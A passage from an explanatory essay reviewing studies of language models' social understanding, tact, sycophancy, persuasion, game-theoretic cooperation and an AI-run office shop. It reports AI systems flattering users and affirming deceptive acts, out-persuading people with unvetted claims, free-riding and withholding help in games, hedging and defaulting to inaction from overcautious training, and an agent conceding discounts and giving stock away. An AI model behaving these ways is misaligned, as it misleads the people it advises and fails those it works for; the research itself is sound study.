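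Michal Kosinski of Stanford proposed in early 2023 that theory of mind might have emerged in language models without anyone designing it. In the 2024 version of his study, he used 40 new false-belief tasks and counted a task as solved only if the model also got matched control stories right, such as ones in which the character's belief was true. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, which *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes as about the level of six-year-old children.

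In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people on several kinds of test. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at understanding false beliefs, irony and hints. It did worse at recognising a faux pas, such as a customer calling a café's curtains ugly without knowing that the owner has just chosen them. Follow-up questions suggested that GPT-4 could work out what the customer probably knew but tended to avoid committing to an answer.

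Ullman thought that failures on altered stories should count for more than a high average score. If a program answers a hundred problems like 5 × 5 correctly and then fails at 213 × 261, he argued, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply. But people who can multiply also get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads, because it demands more memory. A failure on an altered story might likewise have a cause other than a poor understanding of beliefs.

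### What the models missed

*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) investigates which step the models got wrong. In one story, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam". She is delighted, and the model has to say which of the two she loves eating. GPT-4 answered correctly about 20% of the time across 14 such stories. Guessing would have given 50%, so the labels were misleading it.

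The researchers then added one hint at a time. Saying that anyone could see inside the container made no difference. When they added that Anna looked at the container after reading the label, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 40%. When they added that she looked and recognised what was inside, it rose to 90%. With a sentence of the same length about recognising what was written on the label, accuracy was only 27%, so the extra words alone can't explain the improvement.

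Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 lacked the common-sense assumption that people usually recognise what they look at, and could reason about Anna's belief once it had that assumption. This seems right, although the hint that worked nearly gives the answer away. Lacking the assumption is a smaller failure than having no notion of belief, but it would still be serious in an adviser, because people telling a story leave out the steps they expect any listener to fill in. The tests used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023, so they are weak evidence about current systems.

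### The word "thinks"

Some researchers have reported that explicit mental-state words, such as "thinks", can lower a model's performance. The claim comes from stories such as one where John puts a book in a box and someone else moves it to a basket. A researcher can ask the model to complete either "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the". The right answer to both is the box if John was out of the room during the move, and the basket if he saw it.

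In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested 17 models with openly available parameters on 192 stories of this kind. Using "thinks" instead of an action verb made the models less accurate when the character's belief was true but more accurate when it was false. The effect could be very large. After pretraining, OLMo 2 13B got 54% of false-belief stories right with an action verb and 94% with "thinks". On true-belief stories, the same change lowered its accuracy from 90% to 19%.

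The likely reason is that people rarely say "thinks" about something they know to be true. "She thinks she can still cancel the lease" suggests that she can't, because a speaker who knew she could would say "she knows". A model can learn this association from text and then apply it to a story that contradicts it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring how the word changed the activations of a smaller OLMo 2 model. When they added the same change to the model's activations for stories without the word, its answers shifted as if "thinks" had been there.

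People are also susceptible to the small change that seems to cause this sharp drop. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 open models with 613 people, each of whom read one of the stories. People showed the same bias, and its size was near the middle of the models' range. The first prediction requires models to shift more than people do, so on average it fails here. It fits the larger models better, since they tended to show a stronger bias than the small ones.

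On the main task, people answered 82.7% of the stories correctly, compared with 74.5% for the best of the 41 models and 56.4% for the average model, which is not much better than guessing. Trott and colleagues acknowledge that the leading commercial models might do better. They left those models out because companies disclose too little about how they train them.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tested whether post-training might put models under a social pressure similar to the one people face, which bears directly on the missing-evolution argument. People are rewarded for coordinating well with others and may be excluded if they don't, and post-training rewards a model for working out what a user wants. Models trained to follow instructions did somewhat better, especially on false-belief stories with an action verb, which the pretrained models had handled poorly. Rivière and Jones (2026),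 in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, likewise found that post-training helped most with those stories. But in Kouwenhoven's experiment, further training in reasoning made models worse at them again. The method may be partly responsible, because it compares next-word probabilities without letting a reasoning model reason first.

### Newer models and harder tests

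Leading models no longer show the most basic failure. Kosinski found that GPT-3.5 solved only 20% of his tasks, while GPT-4 solved 75% a few months later. GPT-4 had no more experience of living among people than GPT-3.5 did, so this improvement supports the rival explanation that earlier models were immature. In *OmniToM* (2026), a newer set of tests, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored well above most of the smaller open models on false-belief stories.

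Researchers have responded with harder tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes ExploreToM, in which a program searches for stories that make it difficult to keep track of who believes what. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored slightly above chance on these stories. Because the program looks for difficult stories, the scores show a weakness but not how often it would matter in ordinary conversation. The review also describes a test built from role-playing conversations, in which the characters put their thoughts into words before they speak. Even strong models did worse than people at following those thoughts, particularly the false beliefs.

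Higher-order tests involve beliefs about beliefs. "The landlord thinks she will sign" is first-order, and "she knows that the landlord thinks she will sign" is second-order. Each further person or thought adds another level. In a survey in *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), Hieu Minh Nguyen notes that some studies found language models outperforming people at the sixth order. People rarely need to reason at that level, and they may fail because they lose track of the sentence. A model has the whole text available as it answers, so its high score may reflect keeping track of the sentence more than insight into people.

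*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests a skill closer to everyday social life. Models must plan actions that lead other agents to hold particular beliefs, without persuading them in conversation. A café owner does something similar when she leaves the lights on so that passers-by assume she is open. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks, more than the human participants did, but its success depended more on context than theirs did.

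That last result is the best evidence here that the first prediction holds for a fairly recent model, because people did the same tasks. GPT-5 outperformed people overall but was less consistent across contexts. This combination is compatible with the fragility version of the argument but not with the incomprehension version, which implies that a system couldn't be better than people at influencing what others believe.

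### Watching people

In all of these tests, a writer has already decided what matters and put it into words. People also understand social situations by watching them. In SciTechDaily's *AI Fails the Social Test* (2025), Johns Hopkins University describes a study led by its researchers Leyla Isik and Kathy Garcia. Participants watched three-second video clips of people interacting, doing things side by side, or doing things on their own. They rated each clip, from one to five, on features that matter for understanding social interaction.

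The researchers then asked more than 350 AI models to predict those ratings and the brain activity of people watching the clips. Participants mostly agreed with one another, but no model matched them on every measure. Image models given a series of still frames couldn't reliably predict whether people were communicating. Video models predicted brain activity better than language models did, but were worse at predicting the ratings.

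The language models had an advantage because they worked from captions written by people, and someone who writes "two friends argue over a map" has already done most of the social perception. The result therefore fits the idea that models depend on human descriptions to understand social scenes. Isik suspects a fundamental limitation. The researchers point out that the designers of AI vision took inspiration from the part of the brain that processes still images, whereas a different area processes moving social scenes.

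The limitation may not be permanent. *AI Fails the Social Test* describes models that existed by early 2025, and later work has tried to close the gap. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) uses extra training to bring video models closer to human judgement. *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (2025) suggests that models may have lacked basic information about how people hold and place their bodies in three-dimensional space. If such additions work, the earlier models needed better visual information, which engineers could supply without reproducing our evolutionary history.

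### Reading emotions and passing for human

AI has done better than people on written tests of emotional intelligence. In 2025, Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six language models five tests that psychologists use with adults. In a typical question, a man's colleague has taken credit for his idea, and the test-taker must choose the most effective of several reactions. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people who took the tests when psychologists developed them.

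These tests measure knowledge about emotions, such as what causes them and what tends to calm them, but not the ability to notice them. Each question identifies the person with the problem and lists the possible responses. In the café, the friend has to notice for himself that the woman is frightened and find his own words while she watches his face.

In conversational Turing tests, an AI system writes its own replies instead of choosing from a list of answers. In a study Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025, judges chatted by text for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then decided which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, judges chose it 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real people. Without those instructions, they chose it 36% of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple program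 from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

To pass, a system must follow a conversation and know how people chat with strangers, which would be difficult without any social understanding. But the test measures only whether the system seems human. In five minutes of small talk, a judge has little chance to find out whether the system has noticed that she is upset, or whether it will remember next week what she told it. The gap between 73% and 36% also shows how much the result depends on the character a model plays.

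### Persuading people

Researchers can measure persuasion by how much people's opinions change. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most conversations, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

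Coaching helped the debaters only a little. They practised against the AI and studied what it would have written at each point in their old conversations, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote nearly 300 words in under a second, whereas debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to similar limits, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

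The AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the average number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75%. Participants were bad at telling which claims were false.

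None of this requires much insight into the individual listener. If AI persuaded people by understanding them well, tailoring messages to each person should make a large difference. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagree. One found that messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another found only small effects. Even so, a system that matches trained debaters at their own pace must be able to follow an objection and answer it.

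Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could change what people do. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional fundraisers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. The friend in the café has years of shared history with the woman, and he can succeed without changing her mind,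 perhaps by realising that she has already decided.

### Is a test for people valid for a model?

Psychologists value false-belief tests because the scores predict other social abilities. Kouwenhoven and colleagues note that people who do well on them also tend to be better at detecting lies, understanding non-literal language and avoiding a faux pas. These abilities don't necessarily go together in language models. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* provides some evidence of this. For some models, wrong answers to questions about a situation predicted failure when they had to act in it, but this relationship did not hold for GPT-5. A written test might therefore predict one model's conduct reasonably well but not another's.

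Models have also learned from text that describes the tests. Many books and web pages explain the story of Sally and her marble, and a model could learn from them to name the place where the object isn't. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the training data of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 and found none of their test stories, but a new story can still follow a familiar pattern. Ullman showed how this might mislead a model. In one of his stories, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is away. When Ullman asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a probability of 99%, although Mark had moved the cat himself.

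The story is a slightly flawed test, because it ends with the statement that neither man knows what happened while they were out. But Rivière and Jones found a related confusion in OLMo 2 13B. When they asked about the character who had moved the object, and so always knew where it was, the model's answers still varied with what the other character knew and with whether the question used a word like "thinks".

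Kosinski argues that if a model passes the tests that psychologists accept for children, either it has theory of mind or the tests never measured it. Ullman rejects both options. He argues that a test can be valid for children but not for machines, because a child has seen only a tiny fraction of the text that a model has, and we have other reasons to think that her mind works like ours. This is a fair reason for caution, but if no behaviour could ever count as evidence that a model understands people, the incomprehension version would be impossible to test.

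Researchers can also examine how a model reaches its answers. Nguyen's survey describes studies in which researchers extracted story characters' beliefs from a model's internal activations. When they altered those activations, the model's answers about those beliefs changed considerably. This suggests that the models were using information about beliefs and not just responding to surface patterns in the question, though it doesn't show that they would do so in every new situation.

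Whether this amounts to theory of mind depends on the standard. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), by Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Ullman, distinguishes between matching what people do and matching the mental processes by which they do it. For social competence, the first standard matters more. The woman in the café needs an adviser who realises what she believes about the lease, whether or not the adviser works it out as a person would. But the adviser must be able to do this reliably in cases that nobody has written about. Alon and colleagues report that the psychologist Geoff Bird made a similar point at their 2026 workshop. He called on researchers to abandon inadequate tests and treated generalising across contexts as the core of theory of mind.

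### Can AI systems understand social situations at all?

For situations described in words, it is no longer plausible that AI systems are socially fragile because they don't understand people. GPT-5 did better than people at arranging events so that others would form particular beliefs, and it could hardly have done so without some working model of how people form beliefs. The remaining failures are uneven, and people share at least one of them.

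The claim is stronger for scenes that nobody has described in words. A model that reads about the café may well infer that the woman feels trapped if the text mentions the signed lease. The Johns Hopkins results give less reason to expect a model watching through a camera to notice her fear.

Yudkowsky and Soares's point that an AI system has no human brain as a template may also explain why models need so much text. Trott and colleagues observe that the models they tested had processed far more language than most people encounter in a lifetime, but still did worse than people at reasoning about false beliefs. It is unclear whether people can learn from less language because of inherited biology, practice with other people or living in a physical world. If inheritance is part of the answer, lacking an evolutionary history has made social understanding slower for AI systems to acquire, but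 not impossible.

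## How do AI systems weigh honesty against kindness, and self-interest against cooperation?

A model can work out that the woman in the café is frightened and still advise her badly if it puts too much weight on pleasing her. If the missing-evolution argument is right, models should make this kind of error, over-weighting whichever value their training favored. They should also abandon restraint when selfishness is rewarded. Researchers have tested the first idea partly by asking models for feedback on bad poems and cakes, and the second with games in which a player earns more by letting the others down.

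### What to say about a bad poem

Bob recites a poem and asks Ann, who knows a lot about poetry, how it was. She thinks it was terrible. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, propose that she has three goals: to tell Bob what she thinks, to make him feel good, and to come across as someone who cares about both. Their model scores each remark w that she could make about a poem to which she would give s hearts out of three:

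U(w) = ω_inf · ln P(s|w) + ω_soc · E(hearts|w) + ω_pres · ln P(φ|w) − C(w)

Each ω is the weight on one goal. P(s|w) is the probability that Bob works out Ann's real opinion from the remark w, and E(hearts|w) is the average number of hearts he will think the poem earned. φ is the balance she wants him to see in her, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure honesty, and P(φ|w) is how likely he is to infer that balance. C(w) is a penalty for longer remarks. Ann chooses each remark with a probability proportional to exp(αU), so a higher α makes her pick the best-scoring remark more reliably.

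Suppose the poem deserves no hearts. The table below uses the weights Yoon and colleagues estimated for people trying to be both honest and kind (0.36, 0.11 and 0.54). The other inputs are illustrative, and the scores leave out C(w).

| Remark | Chance that Bob guesses her opinion | Hearts he infers | Chance that he sees her as honest and kind | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.10 | −1.27 |
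| "It wasn't terrible" | 0.20 | 1.2 | 0.60 | −0.72 |
| "It was amazing" | 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.10 | −2.05 |

For "It wasn't terrible", the sum is 0.36 × ln 0.20 + 0.11 × 1.2 + 0.54 × ln 0.60, or about −0.72. If α is 3, Ann says this 82% of the time and "It was terrible" 16% of the time. Without the third goal, the blunt "It was terrible" would score best.

The researchers tested the model on 202 Americans, who chose what Ann would say from eight phrases. When Ann wanted to be both informative and kind about bad work, participants favoured phrases such as "It wasn't terrible". The full model explained 97% of the variation in their choices, compared with 92% for a version without the third goal. The weight on appearances was the largest of the three whether Ann's goal was to be informative, kind or both. The weight on making Bob feel good was 0.02 when she was trying to be informative and 0.31 when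 trying to be kind.

If the model is right, much of people's tact comes from wanting to look considerate. But the participants were speaking for an imaginary person named Ann, so none of their own friendships were at risk.

### The same weights in language models

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave scenarios of this kind to 2024 and 2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and estimated the same weights from their answers. When not told what to aim for, the models leaned towards honesty. One would expect the opposite if training on people's ratings had simply taught them to please.

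Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, favoured honesty more than non-reasoning models did. Their φ was about 0.23 higher at low reasoning effort and 0.21 higher at medium effort, so the extra effort did not widen the difference. The difference may not be due to reasoning alone, because the two groups were different models. For OpenAI, the comparison was between o4-mini and ChatGPT-4o.

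Instructions raised or lowered the models' φ sharply but changed people's only modestly, from 0.49 when Ann's goal was to be informative to 0.37 when it was to be kind. When told to make someone feel good, all three companies' models put a high weight on appearing kind and low weights on informing the listener and on actually making the listener feel good. Murthy and colleagues suggest that this pattern is a signature of sycophancy, but they haven't yet checked it on a model deliberately trained to flatter.

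This is better evidence of fragility than of a fixed bias. Companies that put a chatbot into a product usually give it a few lines of standing instructions, and one line about keeping customers happy might greatly change how it weighs honesty against kindness. The people in the original experiment received a similar instruction and still compromised between the two.

To examine the effect of post-training, the researchers also trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, separately on two collections of rated answers. UltraFeedback favours truthfulness and following instructions, while Anthropic's HH-RLHF favours being helpful and harmless. Training on UltraFeedback increased the weight on information in both models, and training on HH-RLHF generally increased the weight on making the listener feel good. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training.

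So the weights moved in the direction of the training signal, as the second prediction requires. But the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of ratings, and Murthy and colleagues take this as a sign that pretraining has a lasting influence. Their experiment can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of earlier post-training, because the developers of both starting models had already post-trained them.

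### Hedged praise

Choosing among eight phrases leaves out most of what people do to be tactful. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, asked 156 people and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) to write replies to the same kinds of scenario. Another 156 people then compared human and model replies, and preferred the model's in 66% of trials. Judges also correctly identified the goal a reply was meant to serve more often for models (75% of trials) than for people (about 66%).

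The models instead erred by hedging even when the speaker thought the work was excellent. People hedged less as the work got better, and were more inclined to say simply that they loved it. Zhao and Hawkins warn that a listener might take hedged praise for mild criticism, and suggest that training against harmful answers may have made models too careful not to impose. They didn't test either idea. If they are right about the cause, this is another case where training biased the models' errors, though towards caution rather than flattery.

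Judges' preferences wouldn't correct the hedging. The replies they preferred used much the same words and politeness strategies as the ones they rejected, so it isn't clear what they liked. A company that trained a model on such judgements could keep the hedging without noticing.

In a separate multiple-choice test, each model usually chose the same phrase every time, while people's answers were spread over several. Some models kept softening bad news even when their only goal was to be informative. With no stated goal, GPT-4o's answers followed almost the same pattern as when it was told to be informative (a correlation of 0.99), so it was not soft by default.

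### Flattery in use

GPT-4o became the best-known case of sycophancy. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the version used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. Users soon posted examples of the model praising absurd business ideas and endorsing a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

In its account of the episode, OpenAI wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward that limited sycophancy. The update's results on the usual tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

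This comes close to the experiment that would separate the incentive explanation from the missing-evolution argument, since OpenAI changed the reward and the behaviour changed with it. But OpenAI made other changes at the same time, and then restored the whole earlier version instead of removing only the thumbs-up reward, so the other changes may also have affected the behaviour.

The feedback people give on scenarios with Ann and Bob also differs from the advice they want about their own lives. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford tested 11 models on requests for general advice and on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. On average, the models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more often than human replies did. The researchers also gave the models the same quarrel from each side, with the user as the person telling it, and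 in 48% of cases the models told both parties they were in the right.

People look unusually blunt in this comparison because they were strangers writing online and because, for the posts about wrongdoing, the researchers chose cases in which readers had already decided against the poster. A friend speaking in person is under much more pressure to be nice. The test with two sides of a quarrel avoids this selection problem, but it needs its own human comparison, because people who hear only one side of a story also tend to sympathise with the person telling it.

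In a second study that year, Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, including when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI system. Those who talked to a sycophantic system became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again.

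The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Developers have worked to reduce sycophancy since then, so the rates may not hold for 2026 models. Users' reactions are less likely to have changed.

### Is a reward for approval enough to explain it?

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2023 that human raters sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Training on such ratings could produce flattery whether or not the lack of an evolutionary history plays any part.

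But people also seek approval. Yoon and colleagues found that the largest weight was on how Ann appears to Bob, and Byrnes's proposed Approval Reward would make the wish for approval innate. If seeking approval were enough to produce flattery, people should flatter as much as models do. Something else must hold people back, at least with friends.

Part of the answer may be that people want approval from more than one person. The friend in the café wants the woman to be pleased with him today, but he also wants her sister not to blame him next year, and he may want to think of himself as honest. A rater who compares two answers about rent supplies only the immediate kind of approval.

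On this view, evolution helps people by making them care about judgements made later or by people outside the conversation, and a model lacks those judgements because its training didn't include them. Developers could include some by asking users a month later whether the advice was good, or by asking the other party to a quarrel to rate the reply. If the model only learned to delay its flattery until just before the follow-up question, that would lend some support to the argument that the lack of an evolutionary history is the problem. The evidence so far points to a narrow reward as the cause instead, because changing the ratings already shifts the balance between honesty and kindness.

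### Repeated games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. In a common version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting always scores higher in a single round (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), but two defectors do worse than two cooperators. When the same players meet repeatedly, someone who defects now may lose the other's cooperation later.

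Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play repeated games against one another and against simple fixed strategies. GPT-4 did well in the prisoner's dilemma but was unforgiving, defecting in every later round after another player had defected once. This protects a player from cheats, but it would be a poor way to treat someone who simply forgot to return a favour.

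GPT-4 did worse in the Battle of the Sexes, a game about coordination. Two friends want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other prefers ballet. The one who gets her choice might earn 10 and the other 7, while both earn nothing if they go to different places. Over several rounds, the fair solution is to take turns, but GPT-4 couldn't keep to this. It improved when the researchers asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. In the version of the study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, this also helped it coordinate with people. The model evidently had some of the social understanding it needed, but didn't use it unless prompted.

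Newer models differ widely in how often they cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. In cooperation games such as the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. People cooperate about 37% of the time on average in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but the models played repeated rounds, which makes cooperation more attractive.

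Cooperation was more closely related to which company made a model than to the model's size or reasoning ability. Over time, the cooperation rate of Google's models rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash, while that of OpenAI's smallest models fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with a later model. The fall partly reflects size, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

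None of these models had ancestors who lived in groups, yet some cooperated far less than people usually do and others far more. A missing evolutionary history therefore can't explain why a particular model defects, but it might explain why cooperation rates are so unstable. Cooperation among people varies too, but it doesn't fall thirtyfold from one generation to the next.

The final round is a harder test of restraint because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Affonso notes that 10% to 20% of people typically cooperate in it. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in more than 56% of final rounds, which contradicts the fourth prediction. Gemini 3 Pro fits the prediction well, since it cooperated more than half the time through round nine and then always defected in round ten. Affonso could not rule out that some of the Claude models' cooperation comes from not thinking ahead to the end of the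 game. An opponent who expects this cooperation can take advantage of it.

### Does reasoning make models selfish?

In a public goods game, each player decides how much to put into a shared pot, which grows and is then divided equally among all players, regardless of who contributed. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used groups of four and doubled the pot. If a player contributes 100 points, they become 200 and each player receives 50, so she loses 50 and the other three gain 150 in total. She should contribute if her welfare trade-off ratio, the weight she gives their gains relative to her own, is more than a third.

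The researchers compared models with and without reasoning, running 100 trials of each game. They also used the prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give another.

| Model | Share given in dictator game | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
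| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 32% | 96% | 93% |

Reasoning reduced cooperation in every model family, but only slightly in Claude's. Adding reasoning to a single model had a similar effect. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time when it answered immediately and 33% of the time when it first worked through 15 steps. Over ten rounds, all-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions, which gradually declined.

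Li and Shirado compare this with a finding that people who decide quickly are more generous. That finding is shaky, because 21 laboratories repeated the experiment in 2017 and found that hurrying people had no overall effect. Human results in the dictator game also make the models' change look less like a moral collapse. People give away about 28% on average, and reasoning lowered giving in three of the four model families from well above that figure to near it.

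Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, added a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens per round for 15 rounds. If all seven joined the same group, a player who contributed c tokens received

20 − c + 1.6 × (total contributions) / 7

For each token a player contributed, she got back about 0.23 and the group received 1.6 in total. If everyone contributed all their tokens, each player ended with 32 instead of 20. Players could also choose a group whose members had extra tokens to spend on rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target.

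People in an earlier experiment with this design contributed 18.3 tokens on average. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7, GPT-4o 13.7 and the reasoning model o1-mini only 5.4. People also punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model did the opposite. A group that usually rewards may have trouble with a determined free-rider, though Llama's groups had none.

The title implies that reasoning is to blame, but one result suggests otherwise. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The last figure comes from a single run, so the rise could be chance, but contributions didn't fall steadily as the model reasoned more. All the reasoning models in this study also came from OpenAI, so something else about that company's training might be responsible.

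One explanation is that reinforcement learning encourages a model to guess what task it is in, as Karpathy points out. A public goods game looks like an exercise from an economics course, and the textbook answer is to contribute nothing. The tokens are also worth nothing to a model, and the prompts in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment didn't mention a goal, so each model had to infer whether it was supposed to earn tokens.

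*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tests this more directly, because there is no market and an agent loses nothing by helping another. It reports that 39.3% of the private reasoning passages from OpenAI's o3 contained plans to withhold help or bargain with it, compared with 0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which also reason. Self-interest can't justify refusing such help. o3 seems to have applied a habit of bargaining where there was nothing to bargain over, which is the kind of over-weighting the second prediction describes.

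Models released since then can both reason and cooperate. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 against partners who played either generously or extortionately (taking more than they gave). Cooperation averaged 91.2 out of 100 with generous partners and 17.7 with extortionate ones. The models also cooperated more with partners who had a good reputation, but the partners' displays of emotion made no difference. Against these simple opponents, at least, the models weren't easy to exploit, contrary to the third prediction.

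Small changes can still have large effects on how often some models cooperate. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds of a game a model could see. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, however many past rounds it could see. But in another game, Llama 4 Scout cooperated 0.7% of the time when it could see two past rounds, 99.3% when it could see three, and never when it could see five. People seem unlikely to change so abruptly, but the experiment didn't test them.

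### Are models' moral choices consistent?

Guzmán and colleagues found that most people's judgements about a hypothetical war fitted a stable set of weights. No one seems to have given models the same 21 scenarios, but economists have used the same kind of test to check whether models' other choices are consistent. In 2023, Yiting Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 divide money under varying prices, including between itself and another person. Its choices were more consistent than those of people who did the same tasks, but how consistent they were depended on the tasks' wording. In 2024, Avner Seror tested nearly 40 models on moral dilemmas and found at least one from each major developer whose answers were roughly consistent with stable preferences.

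A model can have consistent priorities that are still terrible. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety found in 2025 that larger models had more coherent preferences, including some that put a higher value on the lives of people from certain countries. The tests also present every choice in the same format, so they can miss priorities that change with the format.

A 2025 study by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared models with people on the same dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. But they showed a much stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting. Affonso puts this bias at 45 percentage points in models and 5 in people. Most of the models also had a bias towards answering "no", which people didn't share, so the models' advice could reverse when the researchers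 reworded the question. Comparisons with versions that lacked the final training suggested that both biases came from adapting the models to be chatbots.

This result supports the first two predictions, because a change of wording affected models more than people and the probable cause was post-training. In the café example, a model could answer no both to a woman who asks "Should I cancel the lease?" and to one who asks "Should I keep it?"

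## What happens when AI agents trade with people and work in groups?

An AI agent that runs a business can lose money, and the people it deals with can gain from its mistakes, whereas a model that gives contradictory advice about a lease loses nothing. Trade is therefore a harder test of whether models defend themselves poorly against exploiters. Groups of agents can test two other predictions: that models stop showing restraint when they are rewarded for acting without it, and that copies of a model all fail in the same way.

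### The office shop

In spring 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, in partnership with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates the safety of AI agents. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reproduces part of the agent's instructions, which told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, kept notes and dealt with customers on the chat service Slack. Andon Labs staff did the physical work and, without Claudius knowing, also acted as the wholesaler.

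Claudius found suppliers quickly and refused orders for sensitive items, but it was much worse at refusing discounts. Employees talked it into providing many discount codes, which others then used to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube, one of the heavy metal blocks that had become an office craze. It also offered cubes at prices it hadn't researched. The shop lost money overall, and its value dropped most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of cubes and priced them below what it had paid.

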